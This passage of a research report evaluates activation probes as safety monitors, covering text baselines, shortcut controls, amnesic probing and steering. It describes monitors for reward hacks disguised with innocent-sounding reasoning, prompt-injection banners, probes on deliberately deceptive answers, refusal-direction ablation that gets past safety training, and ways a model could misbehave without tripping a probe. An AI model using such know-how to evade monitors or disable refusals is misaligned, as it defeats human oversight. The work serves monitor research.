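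*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to probes that predict whether a safety classifier's decision agrees with the deployer's own standard. The text control used the same targets, splits, random seeds, calibration and threshold as the probe, but performed worse. By the paper's own account, a tie would have removed this evidence for reading the classifier's internal state. It is useful to decide what a tie would mean before running the test, because a tie can always be explained away afterwards.

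Text baselines often perform almost as well as probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the two at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On replies from Gemma-3-12B, a TF-IDF baseline had an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that simple classifiers using short word sequences detected malicious prompts about as well as probes did.

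If a probe and TF-IDF tie on one dataset, they may not perform equally well on others. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks because the same distinctive keywords appear in the training and test data. It does much worse when researchers hold those keywords out or match the vocabulary of the two classes. A team that finds a tie should repeat the comparison under those conditions before concluding that the probe only reads keywords.

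### How much the original run adds

The ceiling argument also suggests measuring how much a monitor gains from the original run's activations compared with running the transcript through the model again, which anyone with both can do.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sycophancy. The researchers gave a model anecdotes from online forums, added a hint about the preferred answer, and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers had also run each case without the hint, so they knew the correct prediction.

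The researchers' monitor is more powerful than a linear probe. It is a small set of extra trainable weights that switches on only after the conversation ends, reads the model's stored internal states for the whole conversation, and outputs yes or no. The researchers first checked that it could detect information that exists only in those states. They either added a random vector to an activation or subtracted it, and the monitor learned to identify which they had done, though nothing in the text revealed it.

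They then trained separate monitors on the original run and on three altered versions, each to predict what happened in the original. The first version paraphrased the anecdote. The second kept every word but put the whole conversation in a single user message. The third kept the words and the format but added a system prompt explaining that the conversation was a replay. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs with different data splits.

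| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original run performed best every time, but it led the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the confidence interval on that lead included zero. Paraphrasing reduced performance much more, which makes sense because a model's answer can depend on the exact wording.

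The answer margin is the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers in the original run. It does surprisingly well because a model that only just prefers the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. A team should include a simple score like this among its comparators, or it may credit a complicated monitor for information already available from the simple score.

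The original run seems to matter more for some examples than the average shows. For about one test example in six on Qwen3-14B, paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made the difference. Every method did worse on these examples, and the answer margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitors trained on the original run still had the highest average for all four models, often with a larger lead than before.

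On a second task, an agent reviewed code changes after reading a planted note saying a person had already approved them. The original run led the best altered version by about 0.01 for both models tested. For Gemma-4-12B, however, the answer margin alone did slightly better than the trained monitor, though the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that this model had too little training data.

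All the altered versions still used activations from the same model, so this is not a test against an independent text monitor. It also covers only questions with two possible answers and no written reasoning. Within those limits, rerunning the transcript could recover most of what the monitors needed. Oldfield and colleagues did not establish what produces the small remaining advantage of the original activations. A live monitor gets those activations with almost no extra computation, so even a small advantage may be useful, but it is weak evidence that they provide unique information about the model's behaviour.

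### Ruling out shortcuts

A probe with enough capacity can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

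A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real task almost unchanged.

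*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in ordinary text, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the control rewards memorising in a way the real task doesn't. This makes the size of the selectivity figure hard to interpret, though it is still a bad sign if a probe does almost as well on random labels as on real ones.

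Safety probes usually have one label per message or step, and the simplest control is to shuffle those labels and retrain the probe. This shows whether a high score could come from memorised noise. It can't reveal a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. If every harmful example in a dataset is long, a probe that reads only length will do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, just as a good probe would.

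One solution is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. A control probe trained on labels shuffled within each position can still use that shortcut. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

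Related examples can also leak across the split between training and test data. In a published refusal-prediction dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests were also in the training set. Removing them didn't lower the probe's AUROC. But at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, the gain in detection rate from adding activations to the text baseline fell from 10.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Gao also found that an early version of the AgentDojo data contained a marker identifying each case, which a probe could have used to learn which cases tended to go wrong. Gao replaced the marker with a constant before collecting any activations.

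The most informative check is often to change only what should affect the probe's score. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a model that reads screenshots of web pages. In the attacked examples, a banner on the page contained a malicious instruction. The probe separated attacked pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. It also passed the shuffled-label check, in which a probe trained on random labels scored 0.492 on the real ones.

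The researchers then put other banners on the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

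The probe scored gibberish about the same as real attacks, so most of its near-perfect AUROC could come from detecting that a page has a banner with text on it. It may still respond somewhat to meaning, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 matched pairs, but 20 test cases and five harmless texts are too few to tell. Li and colleagues would allow the claim that the probe distinguishes clean pages from pages with this kind of attack, but not the claim that it detects malicious content.

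The harmless banner has to match the malicious one closely. An earlier harmless banner had the same shape and position but differed in colour, length and tone. The probe barely distinguished pages with that banner from clean ones (AUROC 0.537), which made it look as though the probe didn't respond to harmless banners.

For attacks hidden in the page's text or in tool results, the same study found a flaw in the test. A classifier using four numbers, such as the step number and prompt length, got an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes got 0.705 and 0.771. One of the numbers was the increase in prompt length over a clean copy of the same step, which is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. Nobody could deploy this classifier, because a live monitor has no clean copy, but it shows that the test examples can be separated without reading the attack. When the researchers inserted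 harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes tended to score it higher than the attacks.

Teams can build matched negatives for ordinary prompts too. *False Sense of Security* describes rewriting malicious prompts to remove the harm while keeping their structure, then testing whether the classifier still flags them.

### When a probe beats a monitor's own verdict

Researchers can also put a probe on a language model that is acting as a monitor. If the probe does much better than the monitor's stated verdict, the monitor may detect more than its verdict shows, but the gap alone does not prove this.

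Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, examined such a gap for monitors that judge whether a coding agent has reward-hacked. Another model had rewritten the reasoning in the hacked transcripts to sound innocent, leaving the commands and their outputs unchanged. Qwen3-8B's verdicts separated these hacks from honest solutions with an AUROC of only 0.57, but a linear probe on its activations reached 0.94. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.69 and 0.98. (The 0.94 comes from the best of eight layers, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. The worst gave 0.86.)

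The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled hacks and honest solutions, while the prompted model that gave the verdict had no such training.

To find the source of the probe's advantage, the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions. The 8B probe's best AUROC fell to 0.78. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.73 from the same actions, and input length alone gave 0.67. So the actions account for part of the probe's lead over the verdict's 0.57, and the rest comes from reading the rewritten reasoning alongside them. The researchers had decided in advance to attribute the advantage to the actions if the score was at least 0.90, and to the reasoning if it was at most 0.75. The score of 0.78 fell between these thresholds, close to the lower one.

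Only the hacks had rewritten reasoning, so the probe might have learned the rewriting model's style. To check, Shiromani and Richter trained probes on the original hacks and tested them on rewritten versions from other tasks. The AUROC fell from 0.94 and 0.98 to 0.86 for both model sizes, so style may have contributed, but it was still far above that of the verdicts. Length didn't explain the result, because the 8B probe still scored 0.95 on transcripts of similar length.

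They also tested whether innocent-sounding reasoning stops a monitor from reporting obvious misconduct. Sonnet flagged an added command that deleted the tests in all 20 transcripts, whichever explanation came with it. Its verdicts also followed the visible actions in 25 subtler hacks with innocent explanations, where it caught 20 of the 21 in which the agent's commands touched the grader and none of the other four.

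When a hack involves no revealing command, a verdict of "innocent" may be a reasonable reading of the transcript, or the monitor may represent the hack internally in a way that never affects its verdict. These controls can't distinguish between the two possibilities, and Shiromani and Richter do not explain the probe's advantage on these cases.

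## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Shiromani and Richter's probes could detect reward hacks from the activations of a monitor that had classified them as innocent. Finding out whether that information had any effect on the monitor's verdict requires a necessity check, in which a researcher removes the information and observes the model's behaviour. Training more probes would not show this.

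The usual test ablates the probe's direction with the edit given earlier, h′ = h − (h·w)w, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers tend to take a large change as evidence that the model depends on what the probe reads, and no change as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the edit leaves the information in the layer.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

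Jiang's simplest example is an activation with two numbers. Let y be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose the model stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first number has direction w = (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now gives every request the same score, but a new probe can read y from the second number without error.

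The effect on the model's behaviour depends on which copy of y the later layers use. If they use the first, the behaviour collapses even though y can still be read. If they use the second, the behaviour doesn't change, even if the model needs y to do the task.

A refit check involves training a new probe on the edited activations. Jiang ran it on small networks of five architectures, trained on three artificial tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far (Parity), counting open brackets (Dyck), and tracking three objects as they change places (S₃). There were four training runs for each combination of architecture and task. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy after one direction was removed was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

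The networks' own performance varied much more. Removing the direction cost close to a third of task accuracy on Dyck, but at most 4.9% on Parity and S₃. The usual reading would be that the networks depend on the bracket count and ignore the other two quantities, yet new probes could still read all three. (An appendix lists larger losses on Parity, 19% for one architecture and 32% for another, so the contrast between tasks may be less sharp than this.)

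The nine activations in this report's first worked example behave the same way. The harmful ones average (3.25, 2.5) and the harmless ones (1.4, 1.2). Removing the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves only differences along (0.8, −0.6), where the two averages are still 0.7 apart. A probe refitted there has an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.95 for the original probe and 0.5 for chance.

*LEACE* (2023) proves a general result that explains this. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Let δ be the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. Removing w changes this difference to

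δ′ = δ − (δ·w)w

which is zero only if w points along δ. A trained probe usually points somewhere else, because training also takes into account how noisy each number is and how the numbers vary together. For a label with two values, removing δ itself would erase everything a linear probe could use, at least on the data that supplied the averages.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of removing all the readable information before looking at behaviour. They asked whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical properties to predict words.

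Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, removes the probe's directions, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions, since deleting enough of any activation will damage a model. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

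| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Guessing the commonest label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not harm the model's word prediction. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is too few to measure a correlation well.

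This test doesn't rule out that BERT uses phrase boundaries, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. A finding about whether a model needs some information applies to the behaviour and layer tested, and may differ for others.

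### How to run the check

Jiang adds several safeguards to amnesic probing. The full check goes as follows.

1. Read and edit the same activation. This is easy to get wrong. A block in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, returns its own output and the running sum separately. Someone who saves only the running sum gets the activation from one block earlier, which differs from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

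2. Check that the probe's direction carries more variance than random directions do. Researchers often rescale each number in the activation by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, then divide each weight by that standard deviation to convert back. A number that barely varies can end up with an enormous weight. The direction then points along something almost constant, and removing it changes almost nothing. Jiang disregards a single-direction result if the direction has less than three times the variance of a random one.

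3. Remove directions by iterative nullspace projection until a newly trained probe is at chance. If the probe is still above chance when the budget of directions runs out, report how accurate it is.

4. Remove all of those directions together while the model runs, and measure the behaviour.

5. Do the same with random subspaces of equal size, and keep them small enough that the random removals are nearly harmless. On Dyck, removing 100 random directions out of 128 cost a small transformer 59% of its accuracy above chance. Removing 32 cost it 4%.

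The variance check revealed a misleading result in a pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba model that Jiang had fine-tuned on Parity. Removing the probe's direction lowered the model's performance by 0.02%, but this isn't good evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because the direction had no more variance than a random one.

Jiang reports each loss as a share of the clean accuracy above chance, (clean − edited)/(clean − chance). The table gives these losses for that model and for Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, after removing up to 256 of each model's 768 dimensions.

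| Model and task | Chance | New probe's accuracy after removal | Loss, probe's subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Parity | 50% | 54% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba, Parity | 50% | 64% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia, Dyck | 9% | 42% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba, Dyck | 9% | 49% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

For a model that gets 98% on Parity, a loss of 0.71 means accuracy falls to about 64%, and a loss of 0.89 means it falls to about 55%. Both models lose most of their ability on Parity, while random removals of the same size have almost no effect. The Dyck result for Pythia is much weaker because random removal also did a lot of damage.

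I put more weight on the general pattern than on these figures. The four Pythia runs on Parity varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 around the average of 0.71. The erasure was also incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the losses from complete erasure.

The losses may also be too high. Parity has only two labels, so by the theorem in *LEACE*, one well-chosen direction should be enough to erase it linearly. Iterative nullspace projection removed many more, some of which may have carried other information the models needed. The random subspaces have the same number of directions but may not carry the same amount of variance. Repeating the test with a more precise method would help separate these effects.

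One of the small Mamba networks gives the clearest negative result in the study. Removing 23 directions lowered a new Parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still did the task as well as before. It evidently didn't depend on a linearly readable form of Parity at that layer, though it may still have used a nonlinear one.

Even when a linear probe performs at chance, later layers may still be able to recover the information. In the earlier invoice example, an agent makes a mistake if it approves a forged invoice or rejects a valid one. If one number in the activation represents whether the agent approves the invoice and another represents whether it is forged, the mistakes and the correct decisions have the same average activation, so every linear probe fails. A later layer that combines the two numbers can still identify each mistake. *LEACE* conjectures that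 no general method can remove all such nonlinear information without damaging the rest of the activation.

Jiang's results also bear on which layer to monitor. On Dyck, the Pythia probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing a single direction hurt the model most at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 percentage points. The same thing happened in the other pretrained models. The layer with the best AUROC may be a good place to read the information, but a developer has no particular reason to think the model is most sensitive to changes there.

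### Removing less of everything else

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of the BERT study and found that iterative nullspace projection can fail its random-projection control. To remove part of speech with 45 fine-grained classes, they needed 765 projections in a 768-dimensional activation. Word accuracy fell from 94% to 15%, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 5%. The drop therefore cannot show whether BERT uses part of speech.

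They compared two alternatives. Mean projection removes the difference between each class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE, introduced in the paper of the same name, makes the smallest edit that gives every class the same average.

| Method | Word accuracy after removing part of speech | After equal random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
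| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With mean projection or LEACE, BERT seems to depend on part of speech, but much less than the near-total collapse would suggest. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it is simple, and adding LEACE if the controls look suspicious. Mean projection can go wrong when a few extreme examples distort a class average.

They also used another control from the original study, giving the removed labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. If the model was missing only those labels, its accuracy should recover. It returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE and 92% after nullspace projection, so nullspace projection had removed something else. This control is worth running on a safety monitor because it can reveal the removal of other information that a random-subspace control would miss.

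Editing one layer may also not be enough. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, so those layers had largely rebuilt the information. To prevent this, *LEACE* erases at every layer in order, fitting each edit to the activations that the previous edits produce.

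*LEACE* tested this on ordinary language models with up to 30 billion parameters, measuring how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (fewer is better). For LLaMA-30B, removing part-of-speech information from every layer raised the figure from 0.62 to 1.96, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.62. This is good evidence that a reasonably large model depends on linearly readable grammar. But grammar affects almost every word, whereas most safety monitors target much narrower concepts, and the paper itself calls for tests on such concepts.

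### Evidence from a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran an ablation study in a setting closer to that of a safety monitor. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, then gave it factual statements to call true or false. A probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common, and the top 200 had only 22.

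They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the model changed its answer. An edit can also change answers by breaking the model, so they applied a coherence gate, interpreting a result only if the model still answered "True" or "False". It did so every time. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with 16 features in each set.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
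|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

Removing more of the features that were high in both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. In the matching comparison, removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%.

The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Features high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. Some gap is unsurprising, since the probe-only features had failed a test of influence on the answer that the shared features had passed. The probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered, which is the more useful finding. A set chosen by weight and by how strongly each feature activated changed 17.6% of answers, and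 only 3 of its 16 features were among those most aligned with the probe.

This matters if a developer tries to explain a monitor by listing the features with the largest weights. For an ordinary logistic-regression probe on the same task, that list depended heavily on a training setting that limits the size of the weights. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting tried, but the top-30 lists from the two most different settings shared only 7% of their combined entries.

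The coherence gate rules out garbled answers, but it doesn't show that an edit affected deception in particular. In one test, removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model's factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal didn't make it honest. The changes show that some answers are sensitive to this direction. Showing that the model needs its representation of truth would also require a refit check.

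### Perfect detection with a modest causal effect

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) followed a set of features in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, from their discovery to their use as monitors. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary.

Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 9 and picked ten features that each responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. As monitors, all ten had an AUROC of 1.00. The test was fairly easy because the negative examples didn't contain the name, so a detector for the name itself would also have passed. However, Munigety had separately found that the features responded much less when the name was the wrong answer.

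Removing a feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name. The preference, measured as the difference between the two names' raw output scores, fell by 0.3 to 1.2 from about 3.8. But the model was still right on 98% of prompts with the fifteen most selective features removed together. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

That conclusion applies only to the features, not to the information they carry. The features are specific to particular names, so a prompt about Mary and John may have lost only one or two relevant features. All fifteen together accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the names could easily also be encoded elsewhere. By Jiang's argument, we can't tell from the 98% whether the model could still do the task without any readable trace of the name.

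The features that looked best as detectors were often the least influential. The feature for "Sid" responded 321 times as strongly when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, but removing it lowered the preference by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between ratio and effect was −0.56. With so few features this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that the most selective features affect the model most.

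Munigety then changed the prompts. One version used new places and objects, and another reworded the whole sentence.

| Measure | Original prompts | New places and objects | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detection rate at a fixed threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate at that threshold | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Average effect of removing a feature | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

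With the new wording, the features still responded reliably, but removing them had less than half the original effect. This loss of causal influence may not matter to an operator who only wants to detect the name, but the rise in false alarms from 1% to 4% does. Neither the AUROC nor the ablation test would have predicted that rise.

When Munigety used names that were absent from the autoencoder's training prompts, such as Anna and Peter, features other than the original ten responded most strongly. A team monitoring only the original ten could have missed those cases, even if those ten had done well in a causal test.

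### Does a monitor need to pass?

An activation monitor can be useful even if it fails a necessity check. Similarly, a smoke alarm is useful because smoke is a reliable sign of fire, even though clearing the smoke doesn't put the fire out. If some internal process produces both the misconduct and a readable by-product, a probe can use the by-product to predict the misconduct, even though removing the by-product wouldn't affect the misconduct.

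I don't think a monitor needs to pass a necessity check if it only raises alarms. Its developer does need to show that its detection and false-alarm rates carry over to deployment traffic. Munigety makes a similar distinction, and judges the features suitable for detection but much less reliable for suppressing the model's answer. It would be a mistake to discard an accurate monitor for failing a necessity check, especially if the check removed only one direction.

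The objection to relying on a by-product is that the behaviour can occur without it. Some fuels burn with little smoke, and a smoke alarm tested only on wood fires may miss them. A monitor could similarly miss misbehaviour on new kinds of input or after further training, particularly if that training rewards the model for avoiding alarms. On this argument, a model that needs the information to misbehave can't remove the signal without also losing the behaviour.

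This is a reasonable argument for preferring causal evidence where it is available, but such evidence gives less protection than it seems to. In the earlier example, h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first number. Even if the model can't misbehave without y, further training could erase the first copy and leave the second. The model would then misbehave exactly as before without triggering the alarm. The necessity check doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the model needs y somewhere, while the deployed probe looks for y in one fixed direction.

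The truth probe has the same weakness. Removing its whole direction changed 18% of the answers, which is solid evidence of causal influence, but the model gave the other 82% of its answers unchanged without that direction. It would therefore be wrong to promise that the model can't deceive without setting off the probe.

A causal test may show that the model needs what the probe reads on one dataset, but that result, like an error rate or AUROC, may not hold on new data. In Munigety's experiment, the causal effect halved when the wording changed. A team that relies on an old causal test is assuming that its result carries over.

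Before running a necessity check, a team has to specify which of the model's behaviours it is testing. Suppose a monitor detects requests for help with a cyberattack. The information it reads might affect whether the model refuses, but not how the model writes the code if it complies. Erasing that information could then change the refusal rate without changing the quality of the code. Neither result would measure how many attack requests the monitor catches.

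The evidence a team needs depends on what it wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The alarm has stated error rates on this traffic | A test at a fixed threshold on data that represents the traffic; no necessity check |
| The probe predicts better than a text monitor | A fair text baseline; no necessity check |
| The model uses this information to produce the behaviour | Erasure confirmed by a refit check, a change in behaviour, and random controls |
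| The model doesn't use this information | Unchanged behaviour after erasure, with tests for nonlinear copies and for recovery in later layers |
| The model can't misbehave without raising the alarm | Evidence of necessity, and evidence that the model can't carry the information where the probe doesn't read it |
| Editing the activation will correct the behaviour | A direct test of that edit |

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that it tests whether information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, whereas amnesic probing tests what happens without that information. The two tests can give very different results. In Jiang's pretrained Mamba on Parity, copying a late-layer activation from a run with a different answer moved the output scores 97.5% of the way to that answer, even though removing any single direction from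 that layer had almost no effect. Because the copied activation included everything at that position, the patching result shows that the layer carried the answer, but not that the model used the particular direction the probe had found.

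## Why a direction that detects a behaviour may fail to correct it

A developer whose probe reliably detects a behaviour already has a vector that points towards that behaviour in activation space. When the probe detects the behaviour, the developer can try to stop it by pushing the activations in the opposite direction. This would add almost no computation and wouldn't need a second model or a person. It works for some behaviours, but several studies from 2026 found that it failed for others.

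### Where one direction does both

Refusal is the best-known case in which the same direction works for both detection and control. Galeone and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. This direction separated the two kinds of prompt, and removing it from the activations stopped the models from refusing. Galeone and colleagues also cite Kazemi and colleagues (2026), who suppressed a single neuron in each of seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. This got past the models' safety training in 91.7% of attempts, and the same neuron detected harmful prompts about as well as a dedicated 8-billion-parameter classifier.

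Both edits switch off a safeguard, which is a different task from correcting a model's misbehaviour. But they show that one direction can both detect and control a behaviour, at least when the behaviour is a simple choice the model makes at the start of its reply.

Galeone and colleagues found another such choice in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped its output in code-block markers, which many programs can't parse. The model's output matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the closer an activation lies to a token's row, the more likely the model is to write that token. The researchers built a direction by subtracting the row for the code-block marker from the row for an opening brace.

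Projecting activations onto this direction separated wrapped output from clean output. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers on all 32 test questions, and every output was valid JSON with the correct answer. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as a typical activation. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

The researchers chose the vector for its effect on the output and then found that it also detects the behaviour. A monitor's developer needs the reverse, a detecting direction that also corrects the behaviour, and the experiment supports this less than it appears to. When the researchers built a direction as a developer would, from activations with and without the markers, it was almost at right angles to the vector that worked.

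### Moving the score without moving the behaviour

Some simple algebra shows why detection doesn't guarantee control. Let B(h) be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses, and let g be its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation h raises B fastest. Adding a vector αd to h changes the two quantities as follows:

change in probe score = α(w·d)

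change in behaviour ≈ α(g·d), for small α

Training a probe fits its direction, w, to the labels without using g, the direction that most increases the behaviour. Steering along w changes the probe's score as much as a vector of that length can, but it leaves the behaviour unchanged if g is at right angles to w. If g points partly opposite to w, steering along w moves the behaviour in the wrong direction.

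A developer can therefore produce any probe score on demand. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, present a way of training probes to supply steering vectors, and they calculate the required strength directly. To bring a score s to a target score s₀, they add the probe's direction with strength

α = (s₀ − s)/‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Across four datasets, in both directions, they steered until the probe's output was at least 0.9999 or at most 0.0001, and report a 100% success rate in all eight settings. The formula makes this success nearly automatic, so the figure is no evidence about what the model writes.

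In this report's first worked example, the probe output for the harmful request at (5, 1) was 0.69. Lowering it to 0.0001 takes a strength of about −10, which moves the activation to roughly (−1, −7). The probe now classifies the request as harmless with high confidence, but all nine original activations had coordinates between 0 and 5, so the model may never have processed anything like the new one. The component at right angles to the probe's direction is also still 3.4. If the later layers use that component to determine what the model writes, the behaviour hasn't changed.

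Gao and colleagues acknowledge that hitting the target score doesn't guarantee good output, so they also tested the text itself. They used a language model to judge replies to 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds per prompt and the method behind each reply hidden. On the prompts where all outputs were valid, their vectors produced stronger target sentiment than a rival method's, with comparable quality. Because this test used the text rather than the probe, it provides some evidence that the vectors control sentiment.

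In a live system, steering at or before the layer the monitor reads can stop the monitor's alerts while the misconduct continues. The monitor therefore has to read the activations before the edit, and a separate check has to determine whether the misconduct has stopped.

### Perfect detection of invented entities

Galeone and colleagues' main experiment tested fabrication by asking Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real things. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe achieved the perfect separation mentioned earlier.

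The output of a single attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, also separated obscure real entities from famous ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. It seems likely that the model represents how familiar an entity is, and that the probe was not just reacting to odd-looking names.

The researchers then tried to use this signal to make the model refuse. They first steered with the difference between the average activations for invented and real entities, a standard steering vector, but this increased fabrication, as noted earlier. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to unknown names up to 50-fold had no effect on refusals and made two correct answers wrong. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished invented from real entities also had no effect.

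A direction made from the output matrix did better. It was the average row for cautious opening words ("Unfortunately", "There") minus the average row for confident ones ("The", "Paris"). At a strength of 15, it lowered fabrication from about 70% to 40% on 100 invented items and caused no refusals on 50 real ones. "Failed control" is therefore too strong a description of this direction, which also detected invented entities almost perfectly.

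Galeone and colleagues suggest that the detection signal has too little influence on the next word. Near the end of the network, the model assigns about 99% probability to starting its reply to the Norlandia question with "Nor", copied from the question. Removing the detection component from the activation barely changes that prediction. The rest of the activation is about 12 times as large as the detection component, and the copied name dominates it.

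### What the cosine can and can't show

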